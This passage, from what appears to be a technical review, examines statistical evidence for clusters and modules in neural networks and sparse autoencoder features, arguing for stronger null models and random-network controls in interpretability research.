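If ordinary training produces only weak clusters, perhaps researchers can train networks to have strong ones and then study each cluster separately. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which making the connections between two modules sparse led each to specialise in part of the task. It also cites a study in which training a modular system as a whole did not by itself produce good specialisation.

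Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried this on several kinds of network, including the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. They measured the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside clusters. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division they found into two clusters scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Even this small gap probably overstates the clustering, because only the 0.6 comes from searching for the best division.

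The researchers then divided a layer's neurons into four arbitrary blocks of equal size and trained the network to do its task while keeping its weights inside the blocks. This worked, and the network lost little accuracy on the simpler tasks. A small language model with the same general design as GPT-2 learned modular arithmetic (addition in which the numbers wrap around, as on a clock) with almost completely separate clusters.

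To find out what the clusters did, they ran each network with only one cluster switched on, and then with only that cluster switched off. In the CIFAR-10 network, some clusters were both sufficient and necessary for recognising a class, such as trucks. But groups of neurons in ordinary networks specialised in classes too. In Gemma, which the researchers trained on chemistry questions, neither the modular nor the ordinary version had clusters that specialised in particular topics, and the modular version performed worse. Strong separation between clusters therefore did not make them specialise more than groups of neurons in ordinary networks.

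The modular network did have smaller circuits. The researchers removed connections from the CIFAR-10 networks until only those needed to recognise a given class remained. The circuits left in the ordinary network had on average 61 per cent more parameters than those in the modular one. Deleting the connections between clusters cannot account for the difference, because they made up only about 0.4 per cent of all the parameters. Separate clusters may make a network easier to study even if no cluster has a recognisable function of its own.

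### Communities of modules in a language model

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for clusters on a much larger scale, in three versions of the language model Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters each. Clustering that many parameters one by one is impractical, so they used whole weight matrices, which they call modules, as nodes. Each layer has seven modules: four in the attention part, which moves information between words, and three in the feedforward part, which processes each word separately.

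The links came from a chain of calculations:

1. The researchers collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT 3.5 label up to 100 questions in each with the cognitive skills they require, such as planning or working memory. This gave a count for every skill in every dataset.
2. For each dataset, they pruned the weights that mattered least for answering its questions. A module's importance for that dataset was the share of its weights that survived, multiplied by one minus the change in the model's accuracy.
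3. For every skill and module, they multiplied the skill's count by the module's importance in each dataset and added up the results.
4. They linked two modules strongly if both scored highly for the same skills, and linked two skills strongly if both relied on the same modules.

They then thinned the resulting dense network and used the Louvain algorithm to search it for communities. The algorithm moves nodes between groups as long as this raises modularity.

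The network therefore contains no direct measurement of two modules working together. It links them because they share skills, and such projections can themselves create communities. The thinning step is partly random, and sparse networks have high modularity by chance. A community might also reflect the type of matrix more than any skill, because when the researchers pruned block by block, the attention and feedforward matrices lost clearly different shares of their weights. A suitable null model would keep each module's typical share of surviving weights, shuffle the shares among the datasets and repeat every later step.

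Bhandari and colleagues instead used a chi-square test to check whether the communities of modules had different mixtures of skills. The p-values were below 0.05 for all three models at every level of pruning. But the links between modules came from their skills, so the test was double dipping, meaning it reused the data that had produced the communities.

Further training provided a better test. The researchers trained only the modules in the community linked to a set of skills, then compared the result with training an equal number of random modules, all modules, or none. Training the community changed the weights the most but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training random modules, and training all modules gave the highest accuracy. If the communities were separate units for particular skills, training the right one should have helped more than training random modules. The result does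 not rule out weaker specialisation, because a model may store the same ability in several places and learn equally well through any of them.

### Comparing clusters with outside labels

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the communities of skills with categories from cognitive science, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. They used the adjusted Rand score, which measures how far two groupings of the same items agree. It starts from the Rand index, the share of all pairs of items that the two groupings treat alike, either by putting them together in both or by keeping them apart in both. It then corrects for chance:

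adjusted score = (index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index).

Suppose a textbook groups six skills as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and an algorithm groups them as {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. Of the 15 pairs of skills, two are together in both groupings and five are apart in both, so the index is 7/15, or 0.47. Random groupings of the same sizes would average 0.52. The adjusted score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.47 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about −0.11. This is slightly worse than chance, even though the groupings agree on nearly half the pairs.

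The language models' scores were between about −0.05 and 0.08 for every model, pruning method and level of pruning. Two other measures of agreement were also low. The communities of skills therefore matched the cognitive categories barely better than random groups would.

This is evidence only against the claim that the models organise skills the way the chosen categories do. The communities may still be real, because a network can have real clusters that follow a different division. Lange and colleagues' input-based and output-based clusters hardly agreed, yet either grouping might be a good description of what it measures. If one had been used as the "correct" labels, the other would have looked like noise.

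Errors in the labels would lower the score too. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled each question with the skills it needed, and a question about planning may also test memory and language. The clustering algorithm can also cause disagreement. Rubinov and Sporns gradually randomised a network with four clear modules and counted the divisions whose modularity was within about 1 per cent of the best. They found close to one at first, but the number rose sharply as the modules began to dissolve, and the divisions became very different from each other. In a weakly clustered network, a single run of the Louvain algorithm may therefore return a division that disagrees with the labels even when an almost equally good division would match them better.

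High agreement would have been more informative, provided the labels were not used to build the network. Groupings from independent sources rarely match by chance, so a score well above zero would suggest that both reflect something real. A score near zero could mean that there are no communities, that the labels are poor, or that the model's skills are grouped differently than in cognitive science.

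## Groups of features that fire together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways, first by which ones are active in the same passages of text and then by the directions they point in. The two groupings agreed far more than chance would explain, and the researchers concluded that the groups, which they call lobes, are real. But features that vary continuously and form no separate groups would also produce this agreement.

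### From firing counts to lobes

The features came from Gemma-2-2b, a small language model whose weights Google has published. The SAE for layer 12 had about 16,000 features, of which about 41 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers, so researchers can compare two features by their directions as well as by when they are active.

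Li and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, computer code, scientific papers and other text. They took up to 1,024 tokens from each document and cut them into blocks of 256, for at most 200,000 blocks. A feature fires if its activation exceeds 1, and two features co-fire if both fire anywhere in the same block. Co-firing over such long stretches reflects the kind of document more than the meaning of individual words.

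The researchers tried five measures of co-firing. All of them start from four counts for a pair of features: the blocks in which both fire (m₁₁), only the first fires (m₁₀), only the second fires (m₀₁) and neither fires (m₀₀). The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two variables that equal 1 when a feature fires and 0 when it does not:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √[(m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀)].

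The table compares the measures on three hypothetical pairs of features in 1,000 blocks. In the first pair, each feature fires in 100 blocks, and they fire together in 40. In the second, each fires in 900 blocks, and they fire together in 810, the number expected by chance. In the third, one feature fires in 10 blocks, and the other fires in 100, including all 10 of those.

| Measure | Definition | Related pair | Common but unrelated pair | Rare feature within a commoner one |
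|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | Blocks where both or neither fire, out of all blocks | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Jaccard | Blocks where both fire, out of those where either fires | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Dice | Twice the blocks where both fire, divided by the sum of the two features' blocks | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Overlap | Blocks where both fire, out of the rarer feature's blocks | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
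| Phi | Correlation | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Only phi gives the unrelated pair a score of zero. The other measures give common features high scores just because they fire often, so a clustering algorithm may group them for that reason. But phi is only 0.30 in the last column, even though the rare feature never fires without the more common one, because two features can reach a phi of 1 only if they fire equally often. Clusters based on phi may therefore also partly reflect how often features fire.

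Spectral clustering into two lobes, with phi as the link weight, separated features that fire on code and mathematics from features that fire on English prose. With three lobes, the prose features split into a group for short messages and dialogue and a group for scientific papers. All five measures produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

To name the lobes, the researchers ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the highest share of its features firing in each block. They counted how often each lobe ranked highest in each type of document. These counts describe what the lobes contain, but they are not evidence of a boundary between them, since two halves of a continuous range would differ too.

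### Comparing firing with direction

To compare the lobes with the features' geometry, Li and colleagues clustered the features a second time, now linking them by the cosine similarity of their directions. They measured the agreement between the two groupings by adjusted mutual information. Mutual information is the amount that a feature's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other:

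MI = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where p(a, b) is the share of features in group a of the first grouping and group b of the second, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares in each group. The correction for chance works like that of the adjusted Rand score:

adjusted score = (MI − expected MI) / (average entropy − expected MI).

The entropy of a grouping is the average information needed to tell which group a feature is in, which is 1 bit for two equal groups. The adjusted score is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose two groupings each divide 100 features in half and agree on 80 of them. The mutual information is 0.278 bits, and unrelated groupings would average about 0.007. The adjusted score is (0.278 − 0.007)/(1 − 0.007), or about 0.27, so a score can look low even when agreement is fairly good.

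For the second comparison, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of its inputs, to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. They trained it on 80 per cent of the features and tested it on the rest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the classifier's accuracy on each lobe. With two lobes, a classifier that always picks the larger one scores 50 per cent.

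Each comparison had its own null model. For the mutual information, the researchers shuffled the direction-based cluster labels among the features. For the classifier, they replaced every feature's direction with a random one and retrained the classifier. The real mutual information was 954 standard deviations above its null mean, and the real classifier result was 74 standard deviations above its own.

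The paper shows its scores and accuracies only in a chart, but the size of the score can be estimated roughly from the reported 954 standard deviations. For two unrelated groupings that each divide 16,000 features into halves, the adjusted score has a standard deviation of about 0.00006. A result 954 times that size would be a score of about 0.06, with the groupings agreeing on 64 per cent of the features instead of the 50 per cent expected by chance. The score would be about 0.08 with three equal groups in each grouping, and about 0.16 with ten. Groups of unequal size would raise these figures somewhat.

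The result of 74 standard deviations must come from unequal lobes or from more than two lobes. With two equal lobes and about 3,200 test features, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, so even a perfect classifier would be only 57 standard deviations above 50 per cent. Li and colleagues report significance for phi because, of the five measures, it matched the directions best. This choice can't explain results so far from chance, but it makes the effect look slightly larger than it would for a measure chosen in advance.

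### Association without separate groups

Both null models remove every connection between when features fire and which direction they point in. Rejecting them therefore shows that firing and direction are associated. The researchers' description of the lobes as "real and not a statistical fluke" needs more evidence than this, because two quantities can be associated without dividing the data into groups.

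We should expect some association because of how an SAE works. It rebuilds each activation by adding up the directions of the active features. If the model's activations on code differ on average from those on prose, features that fire on code are likely to share part of that difference. A feature that only slightly favours code would share a little of it. Li and colleagues also found the association without using clusters. Pairs of features with similar directions had higher phi coefficients than random pairs, though the difference was smaller at layer 0 than at layer 12.

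An example shows how easily a continuous association passes these tests. Suppose that 16,000 points have two measurements each, drawn from a two-variable normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3. The points form one oval cloud, densest in the middle. We split them at the median of the first measurement, then split them again at the median of the second. The expected share of points that fall on the same side both times is

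1/2 + arcsin(0.3)/π ≈ 0.597.

If we shuffle the labels of one split, the agreement averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√16,000), or about 0.004. The observed agreement of 0.597 is about 24.5 standard deviations above chance, even though the data contain no clusters.

The same result looks far more extreme when measured by adjusted mutual information. The score is only 0.027, but it is about 430 standard deviations above its null mean. Mutual information grows with the square of the departure from chance, so the z-score is roughly 24.5 squared, divided by √2. If the same cloud had a correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.3, the z-score would be 954.

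The classifier has the same limitation. If it used the first measurement to predict the second split, it would be right about 59.7 per cent of the time, which is 11 standard deviations above chance on 3,200 test points. Even higher accuracy would not show that the clusters are real. If we split a single cloud along one of its axes, a classifier given the points' positions can learn the cut almost perfectly, even though the cut runs through the densest part of the cloud.

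### Null models that keep the association

A test for separate groups has to compare the data with a continuous cloud that has the same association. One way to do this for the lobes would be:

1. Describe each feature by a few coordinates for its co-firing, such as those that spectral clustering computes, and a few for its direction.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of all these coordinates together, which includes the association between firing and direction.
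3. Draw 16,000 artificial features from a single normal distribution with that covariance matrix.
4. Cluster the artificial features by each set of coordinates and measure the agreement, exactly as for the real ones.

If the artificial features agree as well as the real ones, the association is enough to explain the agreement. The comparison should also include a statistic that is sensitive to a gap, such as the share of features near the boundary between lobes. In a single normal cloud, about 20 per cent of the points lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the middle. With two equal groups whose centres are four within-group standard deviations apart, only about 7 per cent lie within a quarter of the overall standard deviation. As with other simulated null models, skewed coordinates could make the test reject the null model even when there are no groups.

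Another check is to measure the association within each group. If firing and direction are related only because there are two groups, the relation should disappear within each of them. But in the median-split example, points in the upper half of the first measurement still have a correlation of about 0.19 between the two measurements, which is easy to detect with 8,000 points.

However, the null model must not reproduce every phi coefficient between features. Spectral clustering uses only these coefficients, so the artificial firing data would then have the same lobes as the real data.

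### The shape of the whole cloud

Li and colleagues used a null model of this kind in another part of the paper, where they studied the shape formed by all the feature directions. They started with a weaker null model, an isotropic Gaussian, which is a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix measure the variance along a cloud's main axes, and under this null model they would all be equal apart from sampling noise. At layer 12, the real eigenvalues fell roughly as their rank to the power −0.47, so the first was about nine times the hundredth. At layers 0 and 24, the first was only about three times the hundredth.

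The directions therefore do not form a round cloud, which rules out the isotropic Gaussian. This is not evidence of clusters, because a single Gaussian can also be long and thin.

The researchers then compared the directions with a Gaussian that has the same covariance matrix, which accounts for their elongation. They kept the 100 largest principal components and estimated the cloud's entropy H from the distance between each point and one of its nearest neighbours. Entropy is lower when points crowd together. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance matrix, so they defined clustering entropy as how far H falls below the Gaussian's entropy, H_gauss − H.

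A shortfall shows that a cloud is not Gaussian, which is still weaker than showing that it has clusters. Points spread evenly through a 100-dimensional cube have no clusters, yet their entropy is 17.6 nats below that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural ones.)

The formula for the Gaussian's entropy also appears to contain a mistake. The paper prints

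H_gauss = (d/2)(1 + log 2π) + Σ log λᵢ,

where d is the number of dimensions and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The last term should be ½ Σ log λᵢ. To check this, suppose we double every coordinate. The entropy must rise by log 2 for each dimension, but every eigenvalue becomes four times as large, so the printed formula adds log 4.

The missing factor of one half has a large effect. If the directions have length 1, as the paper's use of their dot products as cosine similarities implies, the 100 largest eigenvalues add up to at most 1, and the printed formula understates the Gaussian's entropy by at least 230 nats. The understatement also differs between layers, so it could change which layers look most clustered. The mistake may be only in the printed formula and not in the code. It would be safer to draw artificial points from the matching Gaussian and estimate their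 entropy from nearest neighbours too, because errors in the estimator would then largely cancel.

The paper's description of the result is also contradictory. It describes the features as strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, and cites the "reduced clustering entropy" there as support. By the paper's own definition, reduced clustering entropy would mean the middle layers are closer to a Gaussian and so less clustered. The description makes sense only if the chart shows the entropy H itself, but the caption also calls the plotted quantity clustering entropy.

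### Scores without a baseline

Later studies have grouped features and checked the groups in other ways. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, followed up the lobe study with 2,048 features of GPT-2 Small. For each feature, they built a network of the tokens that appear near its strongest activations, linking tokens that often appear together. They then compared the networks and used K-means to sort the features into ten clusters.

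They judged the clusters by purity, the share of features that belong to the most common type in their cluster. The main types were symbolic features, which are active mostly around punctuation and digits, and alphabetic features, which are active mostly around letters. The new clusters had a purity of 0.760, compared with 0.754 for clusters based on the features' directions and 0.854 for clusters based on simple token counts.

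Purity has no correction for chance, and its baseline here is very high. None of the direction-based clusters consisted mainly of alphabetic features. If symbolic features were the most common type in all of them, the purity of 0.754 equals the share of symbolic features in the whole set. A single cluster containing all 2,048 features would then score the same, and the new clusters would improve on it by 0.6 percentage points.

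Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues also ran a version with randomly shuffled node labels in the token networks. Its average purity over ten runs was 0.768, compared with 0.757 for the original method. They warn against reading much into such small differences and report no significance test. The clusters barely changed between random starts of K-means, but this stability does not show that they are meaningful. Adjusted mutual information between clusters and types, with shuffled types as the null model, would have given the researchers a baseline of zero.

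### Clusters that predict the effects of training

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Such data can teach unintended habits, such as excessive formatting or flattery. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used clusters of features to try to predict these habits before training. They used clusters because single features were often too narrow to describe a behaviour.

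The researchers measured how well the firing of one feature predicts that of another and linked the top 1 per cent of pairs. They then divided the resulting network into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a successor to the Louvain algorithm. Dropping clusters of fewer than four features left 814.

To find where the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones, they first grouped the answer pairs by topic, using the total firing across both answers and ignoring which one was preferred. This was a sensible precaution against double dipping, because pairs with opposite preferences could end up in the same topic. For each topic, they tested whether a cluster of features favoured the preferred answers more than it did elsewhere in the data. They kept only results with the same sign in both halves of the data, which is a weak filter because an effect of zero passes it half the time.

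When the researchers trained the model Llama-3.1-8B on the public dataset Dolci, the predicted changes explained 90 per cent of the variation between clusters in the actual changes. For predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58 per cent. One correct prediction was that training would make the model refuse unsafe requests less reliably.

This is better evidence than a list of plausible labels, because the outcome came from a new training run. But it validates the comparison of preferred and rejected answers more than it validates the clusters. If training changes each feature by about as much as the data predict, the average change in almost any group of features will also be predictable. Comparing the clusters with random groups of the same sizes and similar firing rates would show how much the clusters add.

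The study also lacks a null model for the clusters. Researchers could build one by shuffling each feature's firing among the texts, which keeps its firing rate, and repeating the procedure. The rule would still keep 1 per cent of the pairs, so the comparison would show whether 814 clusters, or clusters this well separated, are unusual.

### Modules in a model of single cells

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested the links between features but not the clusters (modules) formed from them. Kendiukhov applied sparse autoencoders to Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. In each of the model's 18 layers, he linked features that were active together more often than their separate rates predict, then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the resulting network of features into modules. This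 gave 6 to 12 modules per layer and 141 in total.

A link had to have a p-value below 0.001 in a permutation test. In the first layer, 446,324 of about 10.6 million possible pairs passed. About 10,600 pairs would pass by chance alone, roughly 2 per cent of the links, so most links reflect some real association. This doesn't show that the network has real communities. Kendiukhov argues that random co-activation would give a network without distinct parts, but the study doesn't include a network built from random co-activation for comparison.

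Degree-preserving rewiring would have been a suitable test. Features in the first layer average about 194 links each, and random networks this dense have low modularity, so real communities should stand out. The study reports the number of modules and the share of features they cover, but not the modularity.

Kendiukhov's other evidence came from databases of gene functions. The modules in the first layer matched known processes such as the cell cycle and immune signalling. Kendiukhov also argued that 98.4 per cent of the first-layer features that matched nothing in the databases belonged to a module containing features with known functions. But the modules covered 99.3 per cent of all features in that layer, so the unmatched features were slightly less likely than average to belong to a module. Kendiukhov acknowledges that with so few modules, it may be almost unavoidable for unmatched features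 to share one with features of known function.

Unlike Gemma's lobes, these modules barely show up in the features' directions. Pairs of features in the same module were only 0.075 standard deviations more similar in direction than other pairs, and when Kendiukhov mapped the directions, the features formed a cloud without visible structure. Even a difference this small could look overwhelming in a statistical test, because there are so many pairs. In a layer of 4,600 features divided into eight equal modules, a test that wrongly treated all pairs as independent would put the difference about 80 standard errors above zero.

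### Clusters of tokens in Pythia

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered the tokens a model predicts rather than the model's features. They studied how Pythia-14M, a small language model with 14 million parameters, predicts each of 780,000 tokens in context from the Pile. They made many small changes to the model's weights, using a procedure that favours changes with little effect on overall performance. For each token, they measured how closely the effects of changing each of 32 parts of the model tracked the errors on that token. These 32 numbers are the token's susceptibilities.

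The researchers linked each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar susceptibilities and searched for groups with low conductance. A small group's conductance is the share of its link weight that leads outside the group, the same ratio that the n-cut sums over clusters. The algorithm starts from a random token, ranks nearby tokens using a random walk that keeps returning to the start, and cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. It accepts the group if it has at least 20 tokens and includes no more than 99 per cent of the ranked tokens, then removes the group and starts again. The published rules set no upper limit on conductance, so a group can qualify without being well separated.

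The search found 510 clusters. Many contain a single token in a particular role. For example, opening brackets after a function name fall in different clusters from opening brackets before multiple-choice options. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their members.

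Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with SAE features from a larger model, Pythia-70M. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active, relative to the surrounding text, on at least 80 per cent of a cluster's sampled tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a match. The matching features were usually active on less than 5 per cent of the tokens in other clusters, so they did not match merely by being active everywhere.

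The clusters might still have matched SAE features because of the tokens they contain. Many SAE features respond to one token, and many of the clusters contain only a few different tokens. A random sample of semicolons could match a semicolon feature without using susceptibilities. The missing null model is a set of random groups with the same tokens in the same proportions as the real clusters. If far fewer than 259 of these groups had a match, the susceptibilities would have added information beyond token identity.

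The researchers also measured the conductance of the 510 clusters in five larger Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It stayed well below 1, compared with nearly 1 for random sets of tokens. Using other models avoids double dipping, but random sets are a weak null model because their members are scattered across the data. Suppose points are evenly spaced along a line, so that they form no clusters, and each is linked to its 22 nearest neighbours on either side. Any stretch of 1,000 neighbouring points still has a conductance of about 0.01. A fairer comparison would use compact groups of similar size from arbitrary places in the data.

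Another baseline shows that the number of clusters means little by itself. When Gordon and colleagues changed the weights with plain random noise instead, the same algorithm still found 288 clusters. These clusters averaged 567 tokens instead of 976 and did not separate opening from closing quotation marks. The comparison supports their way of measuring susceptibilities, but the noisy version still used the trained model and real text, so some of its clusters could be real too. They could run the algorithm on 780,000 points from a single normal distribution with the same covariance as the susceptibilities to learn how many clusters it finds where there are none.

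## Features compared with those found in randomised networks

Running a clustering algorithm on a featureless cloud of points tests only the algorithm. A seemingly stricter control tests the whole analysis by running it on a network that has learned nothing and checking whether it still returns findings.

The best-known control of this kind comes from brain research. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A typical scan covers about 130,000 small cubes of tissue, or voxels, and the analysis tests each one for a response. Under the standard methods of the time, some of the salmon's voxels seemed to respond. With so many tests, false positives are almost certain. At a threshold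 of 0.001, about 130 of 130,000 voxels would pass by chance. Correcting for the number of tests deals with the problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with randomised weights. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. In each layer, they checked whether the main axes of variation in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and some did, with p-values below 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

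These two findings have different causes. The correlations come from running many tests without a correction, as with the salmon, and according to the paper they would probably not remain significant after one. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the information it uses is present in the random network. A random network turns each word into an arbitrary list of numbers, but the list for "wonderful" always differs from the list for "awful". A probe can learn which lists go with positive reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

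### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then passes the embeddings through a series of layers. The researchers trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

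| Version | Token embeddings | Weights in the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | The model's values before training | The model's values before training |
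| Control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

In the control, a word such as "cat" gets a different embedding every time it appears, so nothing in the activations can reliably indicate that word. In the randomised versions, the word always has the same embedding, even if that embedding is arbitrary.

The researchers scored 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, a language model read the passages where the feature was most active and wrote a description of it. The model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether those tokens activate the feature. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5.

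In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Features from random networks were therefore about as easy to describe as features from trained ones. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower. Measures of how well the SAE rebuilt the activations also differed less between trained and randomised models than between either and the control. The re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more than the step 0 version did, possibly because they kept the size of the trained weights.

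The features themselves differed between trained and randomised models. One feature from a re-randomised model was active on the token "lat", which appeared in a web address for the Los Angeles Times, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. A description such as "the letters lat" would predict this feature's activity well, but it has nothing to do with meaning. Heap and colleagues measured the difference with the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is zero for a feature active on one token and 3 bits for a feature equally active on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still easy to describe.

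The interpretability score is therefore a weak test of whether a feature reflects learning. It was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. Very small SAEs for Pythia-1B scored about the same as the standard ones, although they reconstructed the activations much less well. Heap and colleagues' entropy results suggest that SAEs do find something in trained models that they don't find in randomised ones, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Their evidence that trained and randomised networks score similarly is also limited, because they estimated the variation between random seeds only for the smallest model.

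### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE but kept the language model trained. Their experiments therefore test whether an SAE must learn good features to score highly, not whether the language model has learned anything.

An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is on a given input, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones:

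- **Frozen decoder:** the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights keep their random starting values, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

Partly random SAEs had headline scores close to those of ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, the partly random scores do not all come from the same baseline. The table gives averages over three runs for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

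| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single most relevant feature to predict a property such as a review's sentiment. Guessing gives a score of 0.50. The soft-frozen SAE achieved 72 per cent of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing, and the frozen decoder achieved 87 per cent. The frozen decoder did much worse at causal editing.

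Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others. For example, replacing the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of 0.50, yet it scored 0.485 for editing. The corresponding ordinary SAE scored only 0.527, and the two scores are close mainly because neither SAE edits the model well. On layer 12 of Gemma, where the ordinary SAE clearly works, the SAE with a frozen decoder achieved only about a quarter of the ordinary SAE's advantage over doing nothing.

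The soft-frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE there, but it is less random than it sounds. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore move it a long way towards a useful feature. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with most other directions, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Much of the performance therefore remains even when the directions can barely move.

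The interpretability result has a similar weakness. The score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen SAE scored close to the ordinary one, but its encoder was fully trained. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests also show that "match" overstates the overall result. Across models, layers and types of SAE, the ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at causal editing in 20 of 30. Still, the experiments show that an SAE can get fairly high scores without learning its directions freely, so a high score alone is poor evidence that the directions are right.

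### A test with known features

The same study tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. These true features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of about 20 of them with random strengths. The researchers gave each SAE 3,200 features and set it to use about 20 at a time, to match the data. A true feature counts as recovered here if its cosine similarity with one of the SAE's directions is more than 0.8.

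When all the true features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, one of these three, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows exactly 20 active features for every data point, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

The researchers then made some features far more common than others, as in real language models. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. These percentages make the failure look worse than it is, because the SAEs recovered mainly the most common features. With the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for about 50 to 59 per cent of all activations. Rarity can't explain the first result, because all features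 were equally common in that case. That result shows that an SAE can rebuild much of the data from the wrong directions.

TopK's success may not carry over to language models. On Gemma's activations, partly random versions of TopK again scored close to the ordinary one.

### The formal test

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a standard significance test. The test statistic, such as a probe's accuracy, measures how well the explanation fits. The null model generates randomised networks that keep the architecture but lack the learned computation. The researcher repeats the whole method on each one, including training a new probe.

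The researchers tried this on three probing tasks with 100 random networks each.

The first task was to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. The trained network's advantage over the random ones grew in later layers.

The second task was to identify each word's part of speech. Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and BERT's margin over those networks was much smaller than its margin over a simple baseline that always gives the most common answer. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is available from the word alone ("the" is always an article, for example) and random layers preserve it.

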